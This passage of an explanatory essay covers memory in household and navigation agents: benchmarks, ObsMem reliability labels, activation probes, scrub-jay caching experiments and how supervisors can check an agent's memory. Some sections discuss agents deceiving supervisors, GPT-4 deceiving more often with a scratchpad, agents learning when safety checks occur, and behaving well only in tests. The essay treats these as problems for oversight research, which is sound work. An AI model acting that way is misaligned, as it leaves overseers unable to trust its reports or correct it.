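The experimenter can improve on Hampton's no-picture trials by replacing the robot's record of the drill with a neutral record of similar length. EmbodiedMemory-Bench uses this method to test whether a model needs the decisive record. Unlike the missing picture, the replacement needn't leave anything odd for the robot to notice. If the robot still names a cupboard with the same confidence, that confidence didn't come from its record of the drill.

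A tester could also give a second model the same request without the first robot's memory and ask it to predict when the robot will be wrong. If its predictions are as good as the robot's own decisions about when to look, the robot may be relying only on how hard the request sounds. The second model is like the friend who can predict that a psychologist will be able to answer a six-year-old's question. Hampton's distinction is less clear for a robot with a memory store, because anyone with access can read the robot's notes. A robot that checks the date on a note is using public information, as it should.

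### Measuring how often general models guess

The language models that might run such a robot sometimes guess when they don't know an answer. The independent testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a set of factual questions called AA-Omniscience. The firm takes the questions a model did not answer correctly and reports how often the model gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

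A model can have a low error rate without knowing what it doesn't know. If it declined every question, it would score 0%, just as a monkey could avoid all errors by skipping every test. To distinguish caution from metamemory, a researcher would have to make the model answer the questions it had declined. If its accuracy on those was much lower than on the questions it chose to answer, it had been declining the ones it was more likely to get wrong.

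The rate also leaves out how many questions the model gets right. Suppose one model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly and another answers 90. If each guesses on half of the rest, both have a rate of 50%, but the first gives 20 wrong answers and the second gives 5.

These questions test facts that a model may have learned in training, and none requires it to track anything. A model could be good at identifying minor battles it has no information about and still rely on a week-old note about the drill, because the note is in its input and looks like knowledge.

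### Labelling records by reliability

ObsMem, the memory system that Zhang and colleagues tested on WorldLines, tries to deal with this by attaching a reliability label to each of the robot's beliefs about an object or device. It distinguishes what the robot saw from what someone told it, then applies fixed rules in this order.

| Label | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Contradicted | Some evidence conflicts with the record |
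| Uncertain | Many events since the last confirmation could have changed things, or fewer events involving several people |
| Stale | At least one such event has happened, or the robot did not observe the fact directly |
| Fresh | None of the above |

Fixed thresholds define "many", "fewer" and "several". ObsMem uses "stale" more broadly than usual, to include records that may still be correct.

Zhang and colleagues illustrate the system with a laptop. If the robot sees itself put the laptop on the sofa, it stores that location as an observed fact and labels it fresh. If Bob only says that the laptop is on the sofa, the robot stores his report but treats it as less reliable, so the rules make it stale from the start. If the robot later sees the laptop on a table, the table becomes the current location and Bob's report stays in the history. If Bob then enters the room while the robot can't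 see him, the system can mark the location as uncertain.

The last step doesn't fit the rules very well. One visit by one person makes a record uncertain only if a single event is enough to reach the threshold. But then a directly observed record could never be stale, because it would go straight from fresh to uncertain. Either Bob's visit counts as several events, or the example should end with "stale".

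### Counting changes the robot did not see

Bob's visit raises a more serious problem. ObsMem stores an event only if the robot observed it, but the labels depend on counting events that might have moved the laptop while the robot couldn't see it. If the robot didn't observe Bob entering the room, it is unclear how the system can count his visit.

The counter may have access to the simulator's full log. The labels would then give the robot information that no real robot could have, because a record would become uncertain precisely when something had happened that the robot didn't notice. Or the system may count only events the robot noticed, such as Bob walking towards the living room. This would be legitimate, and it fits Zhang and colleagues' statement that every memory system received the same visible history. But then a change that leaves no trace in that history wouldn't affect the label.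 If the robot spends a day upstairs and notices nobody, its record of the drill will still be labelled "fresh" when it comes down, even if three people have used the drill.

The rules also don't account for time. If someone switched a robot off in March and on again in June, every record that was fresh in March would still count as fresh.

A robot doesn't need to detect a particular change to allow for one. If people in this house move the drill about once every ten days, at random times, the chance that someone has moved it during an unobserved period of t days is:

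1 − e^(−t/10)

That is about 0.4% after an hour, 10% after a day and 63% after ten days. If looking takes two minutes and a wrong answer loses twenty, as before, the robot should start checking after just over a day. It could learn a different rate for each object, since people move mugs more often than drills, and drills more often than pianos. If it saw Bob go into the room, it would raise its estimate of the chance that the things he tends to use had moved. The model is rough because people often put things back, but it at least makes the robot less sure of a memory the longer it goes without looking.

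### What the labels contributed

The labels probably account for only a small part of ObsMem's lead over the other memory systems on WorldLines. On a subset of 62 questions, withholding the records that carry the labels lowered ObsMem's score from 0.699 to 0.651, equivalent to about three fewer correct answers.

Six of those questions concerned things that stayed hidden until the robot observed them. Without the labels, ObsMem's score on these questions fell from 0.278 to zero. Zhang and colleagues suggest that tracking reliability is especially useful when the robot can see only part of what happens. But each answer could earn 0 to 3 points, so 0.278 is only 5 points out of 18. ObsMem also scored zero on these questions when it had the labels but not the language model that selects which records to use, and six questions are too few to show which component made the difference.

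WorldLines also has no questions that an agent ought to decline. Its annotators checked whether the robot's visible history contained the answer to each question, and revised or removed the questions for which it didn't. This makes marking fair, but a system loses no marks by never admitting doubt. A benchmark can credit a robot for correctly saying "someone may have moved it" only if that is the best answer to at least some of its questions.

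Since the simulator tracks the true location of every object, researchers could test the labels directly by calculating how often the records with each label are correct. The labels would be informative if 98% of fresh records and 60% of uncertain ones were right, but useless if both figures were 90%, however well the system answered questions.

Even an accurate label helps only if the agent acts on it. *Seeing, Maintaining, and Learning* includes in memory management the task of stopping stale or conflicting records from guiding later actions, which a label alone doesn't do. To test whether the robot uses its labels, an experimenter could change the label on its record of the drill from "fresh" to "uncertain" and leave the rest of the record the same. The robot should then go and look more often, but only when looking takes little enough effort to be worth it.

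## What memory tests tell a person supervising an agent

Someone who supervises a household robot needs to know whether the robot's memory of the house is accurate and whether there is any way to find out what it remembers. A robot may go straight to the drill but give the wrong location when asked, or it may report exactly what it remembers when that memory is a week out of date. Animal experiments deal almost entirely with accuracy, since nobody can ask a jay where its worms are and compare the answer with where it searches.

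### Comparing four records

A supervisor can compare four locations for an object such as a drill: where it actually is, where the robot's actions imply it is, where the robot's memory store places it, and where the robot reports it is. A simulator provides the actual location, but in a real house someone has to look for the object.

The robot's actions are the hardest to interpret. Opening cupboard A suggests that the robot expects the drill to be there only if it is looking for the drill and could have opened cupboard B just as easily. If A is on the way to B, a robot that is fairly sure the drill is in B might still check A first, so the cupboards should be equally far from the robot.

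Suppose the drill starts in A, and someone moves it to B while the robot watches. An hour later, the experimenter makes two copies of the robot, asks one to fetch the drill, and asks the other, "Where is the drill?" The experimenter uses two copies because a single robot that had just answered the question would have its own answer in its context when it started to search. The drill is in B in every row of this table.

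| First cupboard opened | Store | Report | What this suggests | Trial that would help to decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | B | B | It recorded the move and used the record | Take the drill out and put it back in A |
| A | A | A | It missed the move, or has since lost it | Ask where the drill is just after the move |
| A | B | A | It did not read the new record, or trusted an older one | Put the new record directly into its context |
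| A | B | B | It can find the location but doesn't act on it, or can't open B | Put the drill in B behind a glass door with the same latch |
| B | B | A | It misreports, or it misunderstood the question | Reword the question, and ask about other objects |
| B | A | A | It is acting on information from outside the store | Clear its context and run the trial again |

A robot that guesses opens B half the time, so one trial can produce several of these patterns by luck. The chance that it would open B in all of 20 trials by guessing is about one in a million.

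When all three of the robot's records point to A, the store and the report agree, so a supervisor who compared only those two would find nothing wrong. If the robot answers correctly just after the move but incorrectly an hour later, it has forgotten the move, whereas if it is wrong from the start, it never took in the move.

A supervisor can tell two kinds of failure apart by putting the new record into the robot's context. If the robot then goes to B, it had failed to find the record. If it still goes to A, it has the record but isn't using it, like the models in EmbodiedMemory-Bench whose actions contradicted their own history.

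A robot that fetches the drill correctly but gives a wrong report about it isn't necessarily being deceptive. It may have taken the question to be about this morning, or the part that writes its answers may search its memory store differently from the part that plans its movements. The supervisor could ask about a dozen objects, including a few that the robot had moved against instructions. If the robot gave wrong answers only about those few, an ordinary retrieval fault would be an unlikely explanation.

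The last row should worry a supervisor most, because the robot has information that appears in neither its notes nor its answers. The cause may be harmless, such as a camera frame of the move that is still in its context.

### Running the same moment again

An experimenter can save the complete state of a simulated house and agent just before a request, then run that moment again with one thing changed. Nobody can do this with an animal, because the first attempt adds to its experience. Language models often choose their words partly at random, so the experimenter must either use the same random numbers in every run or repeat each version several times.

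*Spatial Memory by Agents, for Agents* (2026) uses a similar method to compare memory stores. The same small language model controlled a simulated robot from the same starting points, and only the store and the tools for searching it differed. Each store came from one earlier survey of the house, and the model could read the store but not change it. Over three repeats of 20 navigation goals, the robot succeeded in about 35 of 60 attempts (58.3%) with a store that an AI agent had designed and about 6 of 60 (10.0%) with an existing system called ReMEmbR.

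The stores and their search tools must have made the difference, but the result doesn't show which mattered more. Giving the model the necessary facts directly, as in MeMoREval, would show how many failures had other causes.

### Reading a memory from inside the network

A supervisor can read an agent's memory if it is stored as notes. When the memory is in the agent's internal activations, someone has to build a decoder (also called a probe), a small program that predicts some fact about the world from the activations.

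For the drill, the experimenter would run hundreds of trials and save the activations at a moment when both cupboards are closed. The decoder then learns a weight for each activation and predicts cupboard B when:

w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + … + wₙzₙ + b > 0

Here the z values are the activations, the w values are the weights and b is a constant. The experimenter checks the predictions on new trials. Researchers often prefer a simple weighted sum because a more complex program might compute the answer itself instead of reading it from the activations.

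Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) gave an early example for navigation in *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*. They trained agents to reach a point such as "5 metres north and 2 metres west of the start" in simulated copies of real houses. The agents were blind and could sense only their own movement. Nothing in the design of their recurrent network favoured making maps.

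The agents reached the goal 95.1% of the time in houses they had never visited. When Wijmans and colleagues limited the agents' memory to the current step, success fell to nearly zero. Performance kept improving until the memory covered about 1,000 steps, or 89 metres of travel on average. This shows that the agents used information from far back in the episode.

To find out what the information was, the researchers trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from an agent's final internal state. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5%, compared with 12.5% for plans decoded from a network with random weights that they led along the same routes.

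Researchers also gave a second blind agent the first agent's final memory and had it travel from the original starting point to the same goal. It scored 85.0% on a measure of how close its routes came to the shortest possible, with failures counting as zero, compared with 62.9% for the first agent. But the second agent still scored about 72% when it started with an empty memory, so the transplanted memory accounts for only about 13 of the 22 points. The memory helped equally on the way back from the goal to the start, so it was more than a list of turns to repeat.

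*Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (2025) reports that decoders could use a foraging agent's current internal state to recover its position up to 50 to 100 steps into the past or future. Predicting future positions is limited evidence of planning, because an agent that keeps going in the same direction is easy to predict.

In *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (2026), simulated drones had to avoid other aircraft. A recurrent agent reached the hardest stage of training, with ten other aircraft, while an agent without memory fell behind. Decoders applied to the recurrent agent's internal state recovered its position, its distance from the nearest aircraft and some information no longer in its observations. They did best at predicting its next action, but this is weak evidence of memory because the network chooses its action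 from that same state.

*Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States* (2025) describes decoders for all 33 hidden layers of the language model inside OpenVLA, a model that turns images and instructions into robot movements. The decoders predict 224 facts about objects, such as whether a container is open and what is inside it. To test memory with them, an experimenter would have to use facts that the current image doesn't show.

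In *Emergent World Representations in OpenVLA*, Molinari, Nevali and colleagues (2025) decoded changes between successive states of the robot's surroundings from OpenVLA's activations. The decoders did better on these activations than on a baseline, and they conclude that the model contains an internal world model. *Progress Probes $P^2$* (2026) proposes running linear decoders during a task so that a supervisor could monitor the robot. It tests π0.5, the robot model that Dai and colleagues used in RoboMME.

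A decoder used to supervise an agent has to recover what the agent believes, even when the belief is false. The experimenter could train one on trials in which the robot saw every move, then test it on trials in which someone moved the drill while the robot was upstairs. The decoder should report the cupboard where the robot last saw the drill. If it reports the new cupboard, it is using some clue to the drill's actual location, such as a door left ajar.

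### Why an agent may not use what a decoder finds

A decoder learns its own weights. The parts of the network that determine the robot's actions use different weights, which may not respond to the pattern of activity that distinguishes A from B. The activations would then contain the drill's location, but it would not affect what the robot did.

Decoding a map from a memory doesn't show that the memory helps an agent navigate. Wijmans and colleagues' decoder drew slightly accurate floor plans from the memory of a random network, perhaps partly by relying on what houses usually look like. But transplanting that memory helped a second agent no more than an empty memory did. The researchers also found no convincing maps in the memories of agents that could see. Such agents navigate very well, so a failed decoder is poor evidence that an agent lacks a memory.

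An experimenter can test whether an agent uses a memory by editing that memory. Suppose a robot has correctly noted that the drill is in B. The experimenter changes "B" to "A" in one copy of the robot's notes, and changes the recorded colour of a towel in another. If the robot opens A on 18 of 20 trials after the first edit and on 1 of 20 after the second, the note about the drill controls where the robot goes. Ye and colleagues ran an equivalent test inside a network by copying the stored state of one shell game into another.

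Before editing a robot's note to say that the drill is in A, the experimenter should remove any clear image of the drill in B from the robot's context, because a robot that still had one would be right to ignore the note. Edits can also show whether a robot's answers and actions draw on the same record. They don't if the edit changes where the robot searches but not where it says the drill is.

### Remembering who was watching

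A supervisor may also need to know whether an agent keeps track of its observers. Experiments on scrub jays show how to test this, because a jay may lose food that it hides in front of another jay. In 2006 Joanna Dally, Nathan Emery and Nicola Clayton gave jays waxworms and two trays to hide them in. According to Sohn's *Jay Watch*, the jays hid more worms in the tray farther from an onlooker, unless the onlooker was their mate. When the jays later returned alone, those that had hidden food in front of a higher-ranking bird moved more of it than the others did.

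A jay could do this without remembering anything about the onlooker, for instance because a dominant bird had left it agitated. *A multi-facetted approach to investigating theory of mind in corvids* (Brecht, 2017) describes a second experiment that addressed this problem. Each jay hid food in one tray while bird A watched and in another while bird B watched, and later recovered its food in front of one of them.

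| What guides the jay | If A is watching now | If B is watching now |
|---|---|---|
| Memory of who watched which tray | Moves food from A's tray | Moves food from B's tray |
| Memory of having an onlooker | No preference | No preference |
| Going to the tray it filled last | Moves food from the last tray | Moves food from the last tray |

The jays mostly moved food from the tray that the bird now watching them had earlier seen them fill. Dally and colleagues found no evidence that the jays were responding to the onlooker's behavior, such as staring at the tray it knew about. According to *Memory for what, where, when and who in nonhuman animals*, the researchers also cautioned that the jays need not have a humanlike understanding of other minds.

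van der Vaart, Verbrugge and Hemelrijk (2012), in *Corvid Re-Caching without 'Theory of Mind'*, offered a computer model in which stress explains why jays move their food. An onlooker makes the simulated bird anxious, so it hides and re-hides food more often. This muddles its memory of where the food is. When it comes back, it searches more empty places, which causes more stress and makes it move more food. The simulated birds behaved much like real ones in two experiments, although they couldn't remember who had watched them or even whether anyone had. The fit is less impressive than a successful prediction, because the researchers adjusted three settings to match the real birds.

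They did not simulate the experiment with two onlookers, and acknowledged that doing so would require an extra rule. For example, seeing bird A might revive the stress the jay felt when hiding food in front of A, leading the jay to move that food.

If the model is right, any stress should make jays hide more food. Thom and Clayton tested this in *Re-caching by Western Scrub-Jays (Aphelocoma californica) Cannot Be Attributed to Stress* (2013) by secretly emptying trays in which eight jays had hidden peanuts. When the jays returned, they hid no more new peanuts than they did after getting back a tray they had never put food in. They put a smaller share of the new peanuts in the emptied tray, which shows that they had noticed the theft.

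In another experiment, the same jays hid peanuts in a single tray over two sessions, one in private and one in front of an onlooker. Later they moved a larger share of the peanuts the onlooker had seen them hide than of those they had hidden in private. The published model can't easily explain this, because failing to find one peanut should make a jay move whatever is nearby, and peanuts from both sessions were in the same tray.

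This is strong evidence against the model as published, but it has some gaps. Thom and Clayton did not measure stress directly, and they counted how many peanuts the jays hid, not how often the jays moved each one while an onlooker was present. The evidence also does not rule out the extra rule, since a jay could associate stress with particular peanuts. But such a jay would still have a memory that links certain food to an onlooker's presence, and that link is what matters to a supervisor.

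Related findings have not always been replicated. In *Little evidence that Eurasian jays protect their caches by responding to cues*, Amodio, Farrar and colleagues (2021) ran five experiments, some of them repeats of earlier work. They found little evidence that Eurasian jays change what they hide, or where they hide it, based on what another bird can see or wants to eat. These experiments tested different birds and a different effect from the 2006 study, so they don't overturn it, but they are a reason to repeat it.

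The observer in a test also has to be convincing. *Difficulties when using video playback to investigate social cognition in California scrub-jays* reports that the jays hid and moved their food the same way whether or not a video showed another jay. A robot that ignores a simulated person may still respond to a real one.

The design with two onlookers adapts well to a household robot. Suppose only Ann sees the robot move the drill, and only Bob sees it move a torch. Each later asks the robot whether anything has moved that they don't know about. A robot that remembers who saw each move will tell Ann about the torch and Bob about the drill, while one that remembers only the moves will tell each of them about both objects. The experimenter can then swap the two names in the robot's record and repeat the questions. If the robot is using that record, its answers will swap too.

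Replay can also show whether a robot behaves differently when someone is watching. The experimenter runs the same request with and without a person in the room. A robot should slow down near people, so the comparison should focus on behavior that an observer shouldn't change, such as whether the robot reports a glass it has broken.

### Is an agent with a memory easier or harder to supervise?

In *Episodic memory in AI agents poses risks that should be studied*, DeChant (2025) argues that remembering past events will make agents more capable and, in some ways, harder to understand and control. One risk is deception. An agent can deny something without remembering anything, but to keep up a false account for weeks, it has to remember both what it did and what it said.

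DeChant cites a simulated experiment in which GPT-4 came under pressure to act illegally. It deceived people about three times as often when it had a text scratchpad. DeChant treats the scratchpad as a crude form of memory, but GPT-4 used it to write out its reasoning, so the extra reasoning, rather than memory, may explain the increase.

DeChant also expects privacy problems, since one member of a household could use a robot's memories to spy on another. Memories may also lead to actions that nobody foresaw. A robot that once saw its owner borrow sugar from the flat next door might walk in and take some the next time it bakes, without understanding that the owner had asked first. Finally, an agent that remembers its past could learn when safety checks usually happen and what they look like.

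On the other side, DeChant points out that memories can tell people what an agent did when nobody was there, which is also the first step in explaining why it did it. They are unusually easy to control as well. An agent with internet access can look up almost any public fact, but it can't look up what it did last Tuesday if its supervisor has removed the record. DeChant therefore proposes four principles:

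- People should be able to interpret the agent's memories.
- Users should be able to add and delete memories.
- Users should be able to detach the memories from the rest of the system.
- The agent should not be able to edit its own memories.

An agent can update outdated information without breaking the ban on editing if it adds a new record and leaves the old one unchanged. For example, it can record each new location of the drill with a date instead of overwriting the previous one. Letting users delete memories is harder to reconcile with supervision, because a deletion that protects someone's privacy may also remove evidence of what the robot did. A sensible compromise would be to keep a permanent note that something was deleted, without the deleted content.

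Comparing a readable memory with the likely alternatives strengthens the case for it. An agent that works all day has to carry information forward, and without a store it will do so in its context or its activations. The blind navigation agents had no store but still carried a partial map of each house, which Wijmans and colleagues could recover only roughly. If the agents had kept notes, anyone could have read them. The legged robot in *Remember Where You Walk* (2026) has an intermediate design. Its spatial memory is internal, but its training includes reconstructing the layout of a maze from that memory.

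Readable notes help a supervisor only if the agent relies on them. If the robot still finds the drill after someone has deleted its notes and cleared its context, the notes were not a full account of what it knew. Readability also increases the privacy risk, because a spy can read the notes as easily as a supervisor can. But for checking an agent's behaviour, a readable store that passes the editing test is clearly better than a hidden one.

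### A proposal based on squirrels

*Coupled Control, Structured Memory, and Verifiable Action in Agentic AI* (Armesto and Kolb, 2026) proposes building memory, movement and checking into one system, called SCRAT and modelled on the squirrel. Grey squirrels find nuts they buried themselves more accurately than nuts that others buried nearby, so they aren't relying only on smell. When other squirrels can see them, they space their nuts farther apart and tend to turn their backs.

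From this, Armesto and Kolb derive three hypotheses about AI agents. The first is that agents will cope better with unexpected physical conditions if they combine prediction with fast corrections. The second is that they will find the right memory more reliably if they organise memories for later use instead of keeping a flat archive. The third is that they will fail unnoticed less often if a task includes continuous checks and an estimate of what onlookers can infer from the agent's actions.

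These are proposals, and the squirrel research doesn't show that they work in AI. The only AI data come from Armesto and Kolb's own software-development system. Three projects took a total of 9.3 weeks with structured memory and a review process, compared with 28.6 weeks without either. Problems fell from 8.63 per 100 tasks to 4.29 before review and 2.09 after it. Armesto and Kolb treat the drop to 4.29 as the closest available estimate of what memory contributed, but the two set-ups differed in other ways, and none of the work involved a robot.

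The planned tests are more useful than these figures. They would remove one component at a time and measure how often an agent fails without anyone noticing, how much its visible behaviour reveals, and how often the checks are wrong. Armesto and Kolb also say what would count against their view, such as finding that a single undivided system does just as well. They add that concealment by squirrels doesn't justify deception by AI.

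### From the test arena to the house

When Wijmans and colleagues trained a blind agent in one building with fixed coordinates, it memorised the shortest routes and reached every goal there, but it reached none in new buildings. A test in the training building alone would have made it look better than the agents that could find their way around unfamiliar houses.

Tests are also much shorter than the work they are meant to represent. The navigation agents had at most 2,000 steps before their memories were reset, whereas a household robot may keep records for years. A supervisor can't safely assume that performance will decline at a standard rate, because in MeMoREval, joining several histories together badly hurt one memory system and hardly affected another. The supervisor needs results at several history lengths for the system in use.

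A robot with a perfect test score can still make errors at home. If it misreports a location with probability p, its chance of completing 100 independent trials without a misreport is (1 − p)^100, which is still 5% when p is about 3%. At 50 requests a day, a 3% error rate would mean an average of three misreports every two days, assuming that the requests at home resemble those in the test.

Test results may not predict how an agent behaves elsewhere if it can tell that it is in a test. DeChant reports that experiments have produced conflicting results about how much language models know about their own situation, and supports the concern about remembered safety checks with argument rather than measurement. Comparing the records in the arena could not expose an agent that behaved well only in tests, because its four records would match every time.

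A supervisor can reduce this problem by also checking ordinary work. After the robot has spent a week in the house, the supervisor could pick requests at random and compare what the robot did, stored and reported with where things were. If the robot made more mistakes than in the arena, it might have recognised the tests, or the house might just be harder. Recreating some of the failed requests in the simulator, with the same history, would help show which.
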